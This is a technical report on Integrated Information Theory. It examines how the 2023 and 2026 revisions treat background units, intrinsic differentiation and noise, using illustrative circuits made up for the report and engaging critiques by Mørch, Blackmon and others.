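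After the connections from A and B to C are cut, C comes on with probability 0.5 if it was off before and 0.75 if it was on. Its state therefore carries information about its own past that the states of A and B don't provide, and ABC gains an irreducible cause and effect with an integrated information of 1/3. In another example, which uses three units of a five-unit network, the cut raises the total integrated information of the subsets from 0.595 to 0.631. The PyPhi documentation describes such cases as rare but warns that ignoring them could lead users to identify the wrong system as conscious.

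To calculate φs, IIT 4.0 compares the probability of one state, chosen beforehand, with and without the cut. It no longer recounts the subsets after each cut, so a newly created cause can't add to the total. But the comparison still relies on the altered version of C, which follows a noisy rule that the real unit never followed.

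## Units outside the candidate system: fixed, averaged or inferred

The matrix for a candidate system depends on how one treats its background units. Grasso and colleagues list likely background conditions for the part of the brain that supports consciousness: activity in regions below the cortex, the supply of oxygenated blood, and the cells in the thalamus that relay sensory signals. An experience may depend on all of these without any of them being part of it.

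A small circuit made up for this report shows why the choice of rule matters. Unit A comes on next if B and W are both on, B comes on next if A and W are both on, and W keeps its state. While W is on, A and B copy each other. While W is off, A and B turn off regardless of their previous states. Holding W in its actual state gives the pair AB a φs of 2 ibits when all three units are on and zero when all three are off. Replacing W with noise gives AB the same matrix in both cases. The signals that keep the cortex awake work somewhat like W, so it would be odd to use a rule that gives the same matrix whether or not they are present.

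### How the rule has changed since 2008

IIT 2.0 averaged over all possible external inputs, giving each the same weight. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008), Balduzzi and Tononi reason that a system cannot account internally for these inputs, so they treat the inputs as noise. IIT 2.0 evaluated only causes, so it needed no rule for effects.

IIT 3.0 fixes the background units in a definite state. The moment that state is taken from matters because a cause lies one update before the present. *IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)*, a page of the PyPhi software's documentation, reruns the examples from *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. It reports that PyPhi now uses only the current states of background units, whereas the original calculations also used their past states.

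One of the paper's examples is a network that splits into several complexes, including a pair called DE. When PyPhi's developers reran a seven-unit version with the new rule, they found the complexes ABC, with a Φ of about 1.92, and FG, with about 0.07, but not DE. According to the theory, DE had been a tiny conscious entity, and it disappeared because of a decision about the units around it.

The December 2022 preprint of IIT 4.0 by Albantakis and colleagues keeps the software's rule of fixing the background units in their current state for both causes and effects. Marshall and colleagues, writing in the same month, do the same and express it as an intervention, do(w), where w is the background's current state. For causes, this means treating the background units as if they had been set, one update ago, to the state they are in now.

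Fixing a unit removes its causal power because the unit has no alternative states, so its state cannot make a difference to anything. The preprint illustrates this with a five-unit network. With unit E on, all five units form a complex with a Φ of 10.79 ibits. With E off but still able to switch, they still form a complex, with a slightly higher Φ. Fixing E permanently in the off state shrinks the complex to the other four units and reduces Φ to 3.31 ibits.

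In the version that Albantakis and colleagues published in October 2023, one still fixes the background units for effects. For causes, one averages over their possible previous states, weighting each by its probability given the current state of the universe. Grasso and colleagues explain that the present state of the background carries information about its previous state, and that the calculation should use this information. They also note that some people call the new operation "pinning" for short. The preprint used the same word for fixing units in their current state, so a reader has to check which version a writer means.

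### The two equations

Equation 3 of the published paper gives the matrix for effects. Let s be a state of the candidate system, x a possible next state, and w the present state of the background units. Then

p_e(x | s) = p(x | s, w)

To build this matrix, one takes the matrix for the whole universe, keeps the rows in which the background units are in state w, and ignores the background's next state. If the system is a pair of on-off units and W is a single on-off unit, this leaves four of the eight rows. Nothing has to be inferred, because the system's next state depends on W's current state, which is given.

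Equation 4 gives the matrix for causes. The paper writes it in one line, but it is easier to read in two:

p_c(s | y) = Π over units i of [ Σ over v of p(sᵢ | y, v) × q(v) ]

q(v) = Σ over r of p(u | r, v) / Σ over t of p(u | t)

The letter q for the second part comes from Mayner and colleagues, who restated the rule in 2025. The terms are as follows:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u | The present state of the whole universe, including the candidate system and the background |
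| s and sᵢ | The present state of the candidate system, and of its unit i |
| y | A possible previous state of the candidate system |
| v | A possible previous state of the background units |
| p(sᵢ \| y, v) | The chance that unit i enters its present state after somebody sets the system to y and the background to v |
| Σ over r of p(u \| r, v) | The chance of reaching u with the background at v, added up over every previous state r of the system |
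| Σ over t of p(u \| t) | The chance of reaching u, added up over every previous state t of the universe |
| q(v) | The probability that the background was in state v, given u |

The formula for q(v) is Bayes' rule with the same prior for every previous state of the universe. It weights each previous state by the probability that it would lead to the present one, and q(v) is the share of the total weight that comes from states in which the background was in state v.

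The first line is the causal marginalization of the previous section, with weights q(v) instead of equal weights. It still averages separately for each unit and multiplies the results. If the present state uniquely determines the background's past state, q puts all its weight on that state, and the equation is equivalent to fixing the background in it.

A candidate system with a background therefore has two matrices, one for causes and one for effects, and both can change when the state of the universe changes. Accordingly, in the *Getting started* guide for the PyPhi software, the user creates two objects for the same set of units, one to evaluate its cause and one to evaluate its effect.

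### The XOR pair with different background units

In the XOR pair, A's next state is B XOR W and B's next state is A XOR W. Suppose A and B are now on and W is off. The following figures are again made up for this report.

On the effect side, each gate copies the other when W is off, so both units are certain to stay on. Each of the four possible next states follows from exactly one present state, so the average probability of "both on" is 1/4. The effect information is therefore log2 4, or 2 ibits. This value does not depend on W's own wiring.

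The cause information depends on the wiring. If W always keeps its state, it was also off one update ago, so the only previous state of the pair that could have led to "both on" is "both on" itself. The cause information is then 2 ibits. Fixing W in its current state gives the same value.

Now suppose that W flips at every update. Since it is off now, it was on before. Only one of the eight possible previous states of the universe, with A off, B off and W on, leads to the present state. Equation 4 therefore gives "both off" as the cause, with 2 ibits. The preprint's rule also gives 2 ibits, but it wrongly gives "both on" as the cause. If the pair had been in that state while W was on, both units would be off now.

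If W is a fair coin, its present state gives no information about its past. Two previous states of the universe could have led to the present one, "both on" with W off and "both off" with W on, and they are equally likely. So q gives each state of W a weight of 1/2. After any previous state of the pair, each unit is on with probability 1/2, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/4 in every case. The cause information is therefore zero, but the preprint's rule still gives 2 ibits.

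Computing φs also requires partitioning the pair. When W's past is certain, cutting one connection loses 1 ibit and cutting both loses 2, so every partition loses the same amount per connection. The published paper's rule for such ties is to choose the partition with the largest total loss, which gives a φs of 2 ibits. When W is treated as a coin flip, cutting loses nothing on the cause side, and φs is zero because it is the smaller of the cause and effect values.

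| How W behaves | Cause state with W fixed | Cause state with W inferred | φs with W fixed | φs with W inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its state | Both on | Both on | 2 | 2 |
| Keeps its state with probability 0.9 | Both on | Both on | 2 | 1.37 |
| Flips at every update | Both on | Both off | 2 | 2 |
| Fair coin | Both on | None | 2 | 0 |

The row with probability 0.9 shows that φs falls gradually as W's past becomes harder to infer. In that row, the chance that both units are on now, given that both were on before, is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The average over the four previous states is still 0.25, so the cause information is 0.81 × log2 (0.81 / 0.25), or 1.37 ibits. The same matrix gives "only A on" and "only B on" a probability of 0.09 each as the previous state. Neither could have led to "both on", whatever W was doing, but they get some probability because the calculation averages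 over W separately for A and for B.

In the coin case, someone who had recorded W's state one update ago could do better than equation 4. If they knew W had been on, they would identify "both off" as the cause and get 2 ibits. Using the background's past state, as the IIT 3.0 paper did, would give roughly the same result, but φs would then depend on a fact about the past that the circuit's present state does not preserve. Under the 2023 rule, the past is inferred from the present, so φs depends only on the matrix and the present state. This is an advantage for a theory in which experience belongs to a system in its current state.

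These values come from the 2023 formulas. In 2025, Mayner and colleagues added the condition that a system must have more than one possible next state. Under that condition, φs would be zero in every row of the table, because the pair's next state is certain.

### When fixing makes the present state impossible

One could defend fixing on the grounds that IIT is not meant to reconstruct history. Both versions of the IIT 4.0 paper warn that the cause state a system specifies need not be what actually happened, because outside influences also affect events. On this reading, "both on" is a legitimate answer for the pair with the flipping W, because it describes what the pair's causal power would be if the surroundings had been as they are now.

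Another example, made up for this report, is harder to defend. A's next state is B AND W, B's next state is A, and W flips at every update. If A and B are on now and W is off, all three were on one update ago.

If one fixes W off, A can never come on, because an AND gate with one input off stays off. The present state therefore has probability zero after every previous state of the pair. The backward probability needed for the cause is then zero divided by a sum of zeros, and the ratio inside the logarithm is also 0/0. The pair's cause information is therefore undefined, even though the circuit reached the present state in the normal way.

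Equation 4 corrects this. W must have been on, and the two units copy each other when W is on, so the cause is "both on" with 2 ibits. The pair's φs is still zero, which is justified because W is off now. A will therefore go off next whatever B's state, so cutting the connection from B to A makes no difference to the effect.

The repair works whenever at least one previous state of the universe could have led to the present one. In that case, q gives some weight to the background state contained in that previous state. Every unit of the candidate system also had some chance of entering its present state from there, so each factor in equation 4 is above zero for that previous state of the system, and so is their product. If no previous state of the universe leads to the present one, q is itself 0/0. A later section covers such states.

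PyPhi's *Actual Causation*, a page on using the software to find the causes of particular events, describes a check for impossible states that tests whether a state has a valid past state. The check is optional, and the page turns it off because analyzing a single transition doesn't require knowing what came before its first state. With W fixed off, the AND pair has no valid past state and should fail the check, even though the circuit as a whole passes.

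The walkthrough for IIT 4.0 also turns the check off and lists this among the settings its example needs. The check would have found nothing wrong there, because the example is a three-unit circuit with no background and each of its eight states follows from another. But a user who copies these settings for a different circuit would get no warning about a state the units could never have entered, and might not notice the problem.

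### The unit whose φs fell from 0.06 to 0.04

The rule also seems to have changed a published result. Both versions of the IIT 4.0 paper analyze the same trio, A off with B and C on, which the first section of this report described. The values of φs are:

| Candidate system | Background | Preprint, December 2022 | Published paper, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| A and B | C | 0.17 | 0.17 |
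| A, B and C | None | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The new rule is a likely cause of the change, because the value for all three units, which have no background, stayed the same. But something else also changed between the two versions. In one of the paper's six-unit networks, Φ rose from 6,747 to 11,452 ibits and the number of distinctions rose from 24 to 27. All six units in that network belong to the complex, so the treatment of background units cannot have caused these increases.

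The other changes can be ruled out for unit A, however. Mayner and colleagues point out that a single unit cannot be cut into parts, so its φs equals its intrinsic information. Under the 2022 and 2023 formulas, this is the smaller of its cause and effect information. Both versions use the same effect formula, with B and C fixed in their current states. The smaller value was 0.06 in the preprint, so the effect information must be at least about 0.06 in both. The published 0.04 must therefore be the cause information.

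For a single unit, the formula for cause information is also the same in both versions, apart from the matrix that goes into it. The published paper adds a step that sets negative values of integrated information to zero, but that could not turn 0.06 into 0.04. This leaves the background rule as the explanation, if the connection weights were the same in both versions. The unchanged value for the full trio suggests that they were.

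A drop of this size is easy to reproduce. In an example made up for this report, the candidate system is A alone, A is off, and the background unit B is on and flips at every update. A's chance of coming on is:

| | A was off | A was on |
|---|---|---|
| B was on | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| B was off | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The effect information is 0.97 × log2 (0.97 / 0.925), or 0.07 ibits, under either rule. If one also fixes B on for the cause, A is unlikely to be off now, but less unlikely if it was on before. The cause information is then 0.8 × log2 (0.12 / 0.075), or 0.54 ibits. φs is the smaller of the two values, 0.07 ibits.

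In fact B was off one update ago, so A would very probably be off now whatever its previous state. The cause information therefore falls to 0.52 × log2 (0.97 / 0.925), or 0.04 ibits. This is now the smaller value, so φs is 0.04.

The same reasoning probably explains why φs for the pair of A and B stayed at 0.17. The pair's effect matrix did not change either. If the effect side was the smaller one in both versions, the pair's cause information could have changed without changing φs. The new rule did not change which units form the complex in this example, since A and B together still have the highest φs.

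### Whether the postulates determine the rule

IIT's proponents derive requirements, which they call "postulates", from the properties of experience. The postulate behind the background rule is intrinsicality. Both versions of the paper require a system's causal power to be intrinsic, meaning that the system "must take and make a difference within itself". Albantakis and colleagues kept this requirement when they changed the rule.

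One sentence in the accompanying explanation did change between the preprint and the published version. The preprint describes outside units as "fixed background conditions" with no direct part in making the system what it is. The published version keeps the sentence but drops the word "fixed". The preprint's reasoning appeared to support fixing the outside units, and the published version uses nearly the same reasoning to support a different rule.

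In IIT 2.0, Balduzzi and Tononi justified averaging over outside units on the grounds that the information a system generates must come from causes within it. Later papers used much the same idea to justify fixing those units. Both uses are reasonable, because a unit held in one state and a unit replaced with noise are equally unable to contribute causal power of their own. The postulate requires the background to be inert, which can be achieved in several ways.

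This matters because Albantakis and colleagues write that the mathematical formulation of the properties of experience should be unique, since consciousness is the way it is. They try to meet this standard for one part of the formalism by citing a proof that only one measure of the difference between two probability distributions has three properties that they link to the postulates. They offer no such proof for equation 4, and they list the treatment of background conditions among the choices still open.

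The best defense of the 2023 revision is that it corrected a mistake rather than replacing one arbitrary choice with another. A and B responded to W's previous state, so any account of what caused their present state has to use that previous state or an estimate of it. Fixing W in its current state uses neither and, as the AND example shows, can leave the formula undefined. This defense is right about fixing. It also implies that the case against the old rule came from ordinary reasoning about time and probability, which would apply equally to a theory unrelated to experience.

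Ordinary reasoning does not settle which current state the inference in equation 4 should start from, though. Grasso and colleagues describe it as starting from the state of the outside units, but equation 4 starts from the state of the whole universe, which includes the candidate system. The results can differ, for example in the AND pair with a fair coin for W, when A is off now and B is on. A's being off is evidence that W was off, so equation 4 gives a probability of 2/3 that it was. W's present state is no evidence about its past state, so starting from the outside units alone gives 1/2. The cause information is 0.76 ibits with 2/3 and 0.94 ibits with 1/2.

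Using the system's own state as evidence is awkward because the present state then enters the calculation twice, once to infer the earlier state of W and again as the thing to be explained. If A is on now, W must have been on, so equation 4 gives a probability of 1 that A comes on after B was on. But if an experimenter turned B on many times and left W to chance, A would come on in only half the trials.

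The equal priors are also a choice. Suppose that in the XOR circuit W comes on at random in 1% of updates, whatever happened before, and that it is off now. Anyone who had watched it would be 99% sure that it was off one update ago. Equation 4 gives a probability of 1/2, because it starts from equal priors and W's present state is no evidence about its past. The pair's φs is therefore zero, as it was with a fair coin. With the 99% figure, the cause information and φs would both be 1.93 ibits. The first section's argument against observed frequencies concerned the candidate system's own states. It is less obvious that a system's intrinsic perspective requires assigning a probability of 1/2 to a rare event outside it.

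These choices can determine whether IIT attributes any experience to a system. In the XOR circuit with a fair coin, nothing sends a signal back to W, and neither A nor B affects itself, so AB is the only set of units that could have a positive φs. Under the December 2022 rule, AB has a φs of 2 ibits and is a complex, so according to IIT it has some minimal experience. Under the October 2023 rule, the circuit contains no complex, so IIT attributes no experience to any part of it.

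## Where the model ends, and what noise from outside does to Phi

The rules for background units apply only to units that the model includes. The model contains no state to fix or past to infer for an influence that the modeller leaves out, so that influence can enter the matrix only as noise. An experimenter who doesn't know about it finds that a unit sometimes doesn't respond to its inputs as expected, and records a probability below 1. φs can therefore depend on which influences the modeller includes, even if nothing about the candidate system changes.

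### One input line, three values of φs

In the first section's noisy pair, A copies B with probability 0.9, B copies A with probability 0.8, and φs is 0.49 ibits when both units are on. In another example made up for this report, the pair is the same except that all of A's errors come from an input line, E. A copies B when E is off and does the opposite when E is on. E comes on at random in 10% of updates and is currently off.

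Leaving E out of the model gives the old matrix and a φs of 0.49, while including E as a background unit gives a φs of zero. For effects, the 2023 rule fixes E in the off state, so A copies B with certainty. For causes, the rule gives E a 50% chance of having been on, instead of 10%, as it did for the rarely active W in the previous section. A was then equally likely to come on whether B was on or off, so cutting the connection from B to A makes no difference to the cause calculation.

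If E instead holds its state for hours and is on for 10% of the year, trials spread over the year still give A a reliability of 0.9. But a model that includes E now implies that E was almost certainly off one update ago, so A currently copies perfectly and φs is 0.54. The two units and the wiring between them are the same in all three cases.

Leaving out an influence is this simple only when it affects a single unit. If E fed both A and B, their misses would coincide, and the matrix would fail the conditional independence check, as it did for the gates that shared a power supply.

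### What a complete description would have to include

Albantakis and colleagues assume a complete description of the universe. Under that assumption, the model without E and its φs of 0.49 are both wrong. But something also makes E turn on in 10% of updates. If the modeller adds that cause, E's past may become easier to infer, and φs may change again.

The speed of light does limit how far outward this can go. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if a chip updates a billion times a second, only things within about 30 centimetres of it can affect its next state. For a brain modelled in steps of 10 milliseconds, the distance is about 3,000 kilometres.

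Within that distance, some influences fit the assumption much better than others. Input lines fit it best, because a chip's designer knows where they are, they carry one of two values at each update, and an experimenter can set them.

A power supply is harder to include because its voltage varies continuously. The modeller has to choose where "normal" ends and "low" begins, and that choice affects the error rate for each state.

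Temperature hardly works as a background condition. One can add a background unit with the states "cool" and "hot", but its state only determines which error rate the modeller uses. Much of a warm gate's error comes from the random motion of electrons and atoms inside the gate, and so inside the candidate system. A complete description would have to replace each gate with its parts, which would change the units that make up the candidate system.

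Completing the description also tends to remove noise. Each influence the modeller adds turns some unexplained misses into consequences of a known state, and the matrix for effects fixes that state. If the underlying laws are deterministic, every transition probability in a complete model is zero or one. This did not threaten φs under the 2023 formulas, because a deterministic system could score well, but it does now.

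### The requirement that a system have alternatives

In October 2025, Mayner and colleagues added the requirement that a system have more than one possible state. Their reasoning starts with a single unit that always keeps its state. An experimenter can switch the unit on, then off, and conclude that it copies itself. But if the unit is on and nobody interferes, it must have been on before and must stay on, so they argue that "there is no difference to be made" from the unit's own perspective.

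They measure the alternatives with a quantity called intrinsic differentiation:

i_diff = −log2 p

where p is the probability, given the system's current state, of the cause or effect state that the system specifies. A certain state gives zero, and a state with probability 0.5 gives 1 ibit. What IIT 4.0 called intrinsic information becomes "intrinsic specification", and the new intrinsic information, ii, is the smaller of differentiation and specification. One calculates it for the cause and for the effect and again takes the smaller. Then

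φs = min(φ_c, φ_e, ii)

with φ_c and φ_e still coming from the weakest partition. Taking the minimum follows a principle already present in IIT 4.0, that nothing exists more than the least it exists.

For a single unit that keeps its state with probability p, specification is p × log2(2p) and differentiation is −log2 p. There is nothing to partition, so φs is the smaller of the two:

| Chance of keeping its state | Specification | Differentiation | φs |
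|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 0.427 ibits, at p = 0.744. Under the 2023 formulas it was 1 ibit, at p = 1.

Mayner and colleagues also reanalyze a six-unit network from the 2023 paper, in which a parameter K sets how deterministic the units are. The original analysis used K = 4 and found that all six units form one complex. They still do for any K above about 0.775, and below that the network breaks up into complexes of two units. The new requirement doesn't cause the break-up, since it affects φs only when K is above about 2.839. It does lower φs at the original setting of 4, and φs now peaks at an intermediate K. (One figure caption in the paper has this reversed, with differentiation as the limit at low K.)

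The new requirement reverses the result of a third example. Earlier work on coarser units described two noisy AND-like units, with the noise parameter set to 0.05, whose φs was higher when the pair counted as one coarse unit than when it counted as two fine ones. Under the new requirement, the coarse unit has the higher φs only when the parameter is above 0.096, so at 0.05 the two fine units now have the higher φs.

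Every fully deterministic system has a φs of zero under the revision. That includes any grid of gates that never err, as well as the two three-unit circuits from the first section that had a φs of 2 ibits, one of which had a Φ of 21.01 ibits. This is at best a fragile answer to Aaronson's objection, because Mayner and colleagues change φs but propose no matching change to the formulas for distinctions and relations. If those formulas stay as they are, a trace of noise would presumably make φs positive again and restore that circuit's Φ to nearly 21.01 ibits. Raising the error rate from zero to one in a trillion would then take the circuit from having no experience to having almost as much as it had before the revision.

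The revision also changes the results for the pair with the input line:

| How the model treats E | φs, 2023 formulas | φs, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Included, random at every update | 0 | 0 |
| Included, holds its state for hours | 0.54 | 0.32 |

Recognizing E as a steady influence shows that A is more reliable than it seemed. This used to raise φs but now lowers it.

### Publication and first uses

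*Entropy* published the revision in April 2026, with an added passage that distinguishes differentiation from randomness. Mayner and colleagues write that alternatives can come from random transitions, but also from a coarse description when the finer units are nearly deterministic. The PyPhi software now has separate settings for the 2023 and 2026 versions of the theory, so anyone who reports a φs should say which version they used.

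Tanabe (2026) adopts the requirement in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*. Tanabe ran PyPhi with the 2026 setting, reproduced the 0.427 maximum, and derived an exact formula for noisy rings. Barrett and colleagues' critique of IIT, which appeared in the same month as the *Entropy* paper, discusses the 2023 formulas. There seems to be no published criticism of the requirement itself so far.

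In the rings, each of n units copies its neighbour with reliability η (the Greek letter eta), and all the units are on. Tanabe proves that the weakest partition always cuts exactly two of the ring's connections, which gives

φs = min( 2ηⁿ × log2(2η), −n × log2 η )

The first term is the loss from the partition, and it would be φs without the new requirement. The second is differentiation. For a ring of ten units, the formula gives:

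| Reliability of each unit | Partition term alone | Revised φs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.9368 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.999 | 1.98 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

The reliability that maximizes φs rises with the size of the ring, from 0.772 for two units to 0.937 for ten, and approaches 1. The maximum φs also rises but stays below 1 ibit. At the best reliability for a large ring, each unit almost always copies correctly, but the chance that all of them do so at once is about one half.

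Suppose that each unit in a ring of two is 99% reliable when cool and 80% reliable when hot, and that the temperature changes slowly enough for its past to be certain. Under the 2023 formulas, heating the pair lowers φs from 1.93 to 0.87 ibits. Under the revision, heating instead raises φs from 0.03 to 0.64 ibits, so the hot pair counts as more of a unified whole than the cool one.

But noise can't raise φs without limit. The average chance of the specified effect state can't be less than 1/2ⁿ of its chance p from the present state, because the present state is one of the 2ⁿ states averaged over. Specification is therefore at most n × p. Since φs also can't exceed −log2 p, it can be high only if p is neither too large nor too small. For ten billion on-off units, these limits cap φs, though not Φ, at about 28 ibits, whatever the wiring.

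### A circuit that almost never errs

Digital hardware is very close to deterministic. Suppose each gate in a 117-gate circuit, the size of a small computer described in the next section, errs independently once in 10¹² updates, a rate made up for this report. At a billion updates per second, a given gate would err about once every 17 minutes, and some gate in the circuit would err about every 8.5 seconds.

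The chance that all 117 gates give the right output is (1 − 10⁻¹²)¹¹⁷, so differentiation on the effect side is

117 × 10⁻¹² / ln 2 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ ibits

and φs can't be higher than this at that grain. The bound assumes that the specified effect state is the one in which every gate is right. But any other state has a probability of at most about 10⁻¹², so its specification is at most 117 × 10⁻¹² ibits, which is lower still. The bound therefore holds for any wiring of the gates. For 117 gates in a ring, Tanabe's formula gives exactly this value, whereas the partition term alone would give 2 ibits.

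Within this range, φs is proportional to the error rate. A ring of 117 gates would reach its maximum φs, about 0.995 ibits, if each gate erred once in about 170 updates, but at that error rate it would be useless as a computer.

A tiny φs doesn't by itself rule the circuit out as a conscious system, because even 10⁻¹⁰ is enough if every overlapping candidate has less. But a coarser description of the same hardware can easily exceed that value, since it needs only slightly more alternatives, and the surroundings matter again in this comparison.

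### Alternatives that come from the surroundings

According to Mayner and colleagues, coarse units often have more differentiation than the fine units that make them up. They give two reasons besides randomness inherited from the fine units. Many fine-grained arrangements can correspond to one coarse state, so the coarse state does not fully determine what happens next. A coarse update also spans several fine updates, and background conditions can fluctuate during that time and affect the result.

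The second reason is that fixing the background in its present state settles its influence on the next fine update but not on later ones. Suppose a unit keeps its state unless an outside line is on, in which case it flips. The line is off now and comes on at random in 10% of updates. Over one update the unit is certain to keep its state, so its effect differentiation is zero. Over two updates it keeps its state with probability 0.9, and its effect differentiation is 0.15 ibits, all of which comes from the line.

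The revision makes the choice of where the model ends matter more. Suppose a counter drives the line and switches it on at every tenth update. If the modeller adds the counter and fixes it in its present state, both updates become predictable and the 0.15 ibits disappear. An unmodelled influence usually made a reliable system look somewhat less integrated than it was under the 2023 formulas, but under the revision it can be the only reason a system has a positive φs.

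This result is awkward for a requirement that a system provide its alternatives *itself*. Mayner and colleagues write that they mean intrinsic indeterminism, not noise added to the system, and a line that flips the unit from outside looks like added noise. They could reply that, once the background is accounted for, the probabilities belong to the unit because they describe what it does in its circumstances. But that reply would also cover noise from an unnoticed influence, since the matrix records only probabilities, not their sources.

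For the finest grain, they point to quantum mechanics, especially theories in which wave function collapse is a real, random event. If such a theory is right, even a complete description leaves some probabilities between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that the interpretation of quantum mechanics is still disputed. If a deterministic interpretation is right instead, nothing has a positive φs under a complete description at the finest grain, and any consciousness would have to belong to coarser units.

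### Whether consciousness may depend on what lies outside

Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, starts from the intuition that a system's consciousness should not depend on its surroundings. Causal dependence is harmless. Removing the oxygen from a room makes people lose consciousness, but only by changing their brains. The problem would be if consciousness were like being the tallest person in the room, which one can stop being when somebody else walks in, without any change in oneself. Mørch calls such properties extrinsic and argues that IIT makes consciousness extrinsic in two separate ways.

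One way is through exclusion, IIT's rule that a system is conscious only if no overlapping system has more integrated information. Mørch imagines connecting more and more brains in a grid. When perhaps the trillionth brain joins, the grid as a whole has more integrated information than any single brain, and every brain in it instantly stops being conscious by itself, even those too far away for the new brain to have affected them.

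Tononi objected in correspondence that noise in the connections would eventually stop a growing grid from gaining Φ. Tanabe's formula shows this happening in rings, though a ring is much simpler than a grid. At 99% reliability, φs is 0.145 ibits for ten units, 0.72 for a hundred and less than 0.0001 for a thousand. Mørch answered that a grid without noise is still possible in principle, but that answer no longer works because, since the revision, such a grid has a φs of zero. Her other answer still works. She said the grid could consist of conscious things simpler than brains, whose Φ would be easier to exceed.

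The other way is through the state of the background, a point Mørch credits to Tononi. Dropping exclusion would not help here, because the background affects the integrated information of the system itself. Mørch was writing about IIT 3.0, but IIT 4.0 still fixes the background when calculating effects.

A circuit made up for this report isolates this kind of dependence. While a background unit W is on, A and B each copy the other with probability 0.8. While W is off, each comes on with probability 0.2 regardless of the other. W keeps its state, and A and B are both off now. Each therefore has a 0.2 chance of coming on next, whether W is on or off, but under the revision the pair's φs is 0.64 ibits if W is on and zero if W is off. W changes only what A and B would have done from states they aren't in. Exclusion doesn't cause this difference, because no overlapping set of units has a positive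 φs in either case.

Tanabe gets a similar result by changing the wiring instead of the background. When all three units are on, a ring of three and a trio split into a pair and a unit that copies itself can have the same probability for every next state. At 75% reliability, the ring has a φs of 0.49 ibits, and the divided trio, taken as a whole, has zero. But the two trios differ intrinsically, in how their units connect to one another, while in the circuit with W the difference lies outside the pair.

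Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, uses a stricter test, which requires any physical duplicate of a thing to share its intrinsic properties. Part of a conscious brain region could have a duplicate whose inputs come from simple devices that send the same signals at the same times. Under exclusion, the original part is not conscious, because the larger region has more integrated information, but the duplicate may be. Blackmon concludes that IIT should drop exclusion and accept that conscious systems overlap.

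That deals only with exclusion, as Blackmon acknowledges. Φ would still vary with the background, much as an object's weight varies with gravity, and Blackmon suggests looking for whatever corresponds to mass. One candidate is the list of Φ values that a system would have in every state of its background. For the pair above, the list is 0.64 with W on and zero with W off, and it stays the same whichever state W is in. But such a list isn't an amount of experience at a given moment, and its length depends on which background units the modeller includes.

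Mørch's preferred solution covers both kinds of dependence. It replaces IIT's central claim, that consciousness is identical to maximal Φ, with the claim that maximal Φ causes consciousness according to a fundamental law. An intrinsic property can have an extrinsic cause, so this solves the problem as Mørch defines it. The problem remains on Blackmon's test, because duplicates in different surroundings could still differ in consciousness.

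Barrett and colleagues (April 2026) defend exclusion in a brief reply to Mørch. They argue that "intrinsic" can be read as requiring only that consciousness not depend on any external observer's point of view, which still allows outside matter to have a bearing on consciousness. On this reading, IIT's exclusion axiom doesn't contradict its intrinsicality axiom, because whether a larger system has more integrated information doesn't depend on anyone's viewpoint.

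The reply shows that the axioms don't contradict each other, but Mørch had already allowed for that. She reads the axiom as saying that experience exists "for itself", which it can do while also depending on other things. Her objection rests on an intuition about consciousness, which redefining "intrinsic" doesn't remove.

Barrett and colleagues don't discuss the background, but their reading would permit φs to depend on it too, because whether W is on is a fact about the circuit's surroundings. The reading doesn't permit φs to depend on whether a modeller has included the input line E, because that is a fact about the observer. Albantakis and colleagues also require the quantity of existence to be observer-independent and not arbitrary. To meet their own requirement, they would have to show that each physical system has a single correct universe.

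## Clocked circuits and a small computer

Engineers design digital hardware so that each part is either on or off and follows a known rule. This makes the transition probability matrix easy to write once someone has chosen the units and the update length. A circuit diagram doesn't determine either choice, and even in a circuit of two registers and a clock, the choice of update can change φs from zero to 2 ibits.

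### Gates, registers and clocks

A logic gate's output depends only on its inputs, after a short delay while the voltage settles. The simplest register stores one bit (a single on or off value) until a signal makes it store a new one. That signal is the clock, a voltage that alternates between low and high at a steady rate. Most registers store a new value only when the clock rises, so they change together. Between rises, the registers' outputs pass through gates, which compute the values to store next.

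A circuit like this has two natural time steps, the gate delay and the clock cycle. In a modern chip, the gate delay is on the order of ten trillionths of a second. At three billion cycles per second, a clock cycle lasts about 330 trillionths of a second, or roughly 30 gate delays.

If an update lasts one gate delay, every gate is a unit. The clock is a unit too, and a slow clock needs more units to count how long it has been high or low. A register can be one unit or several, because engineers build registers out of gates. If an update lasts one clock cycle, only the registers are units. Their local tables include the logic of the gates between them, and the model omits the clock because every update contains exactly one rising clock edge.

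*A macro agent and its actions* (2020) describes the "brain" of a simulated agent both as a network of 72 logic gates and, more coarsely, as groups of 10 to 17 gates. A signal takes four gate updates to cross a group, so four gate updates count as one coarser update. The transition probability matrix for 72 gates has about 4.7 × 10²¹ rows, while a matrix for five such groups has 32.

*Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) says that an explanation should ideally start from the smallest units that can take and make a difference. Even a gate is a coarse unit by that standard, since it consists of several transistors.

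### Two registers and a clock

In a circuit made up for this report, registers A and B swap their values when an outside clock is high and keep them when it is low. The clock flips at every step. Its next state is therefore always the opposite of its present one, and the rest of the matrix is as follows:

| A and B now | Next if the clock is low | Next if the clock is high |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | Both off | Both off |
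| Only A on | Only A on | Only B on |
| Only B on | Only B on | Only A on |
| Both on | Both on | Both on |

The candidate system is AB, and the clock is its background. In a swap, each register's next value comes entirely from the other. Cutting one connection loses 1 ibit and cutting both loses 2, as in the earlier XOR pair. A swap on both the cause side and the effect side therefore gives a φs of 2 ibits. In a hold, neither register affects the other, so a cut between them loses nothing. A hold on either the cause side or the effect side makes φs zero.

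| Clock now | Previous step | Next step | φs, clock fixed in its present state | φs, published rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Hold | Swap | 2 | 0 |
| Low | Swap | Hold | 0 | 0 |

The December 2022 rule fixes the clock in its present state. While the clock is high, this treats the pair as though it had just swapped, when it had actually just held. The pair therefore gains or loses 2 ibits at every tick. Under the published rule, either the cause side or the effect side always involves a hold, so φs is zero in both phases.

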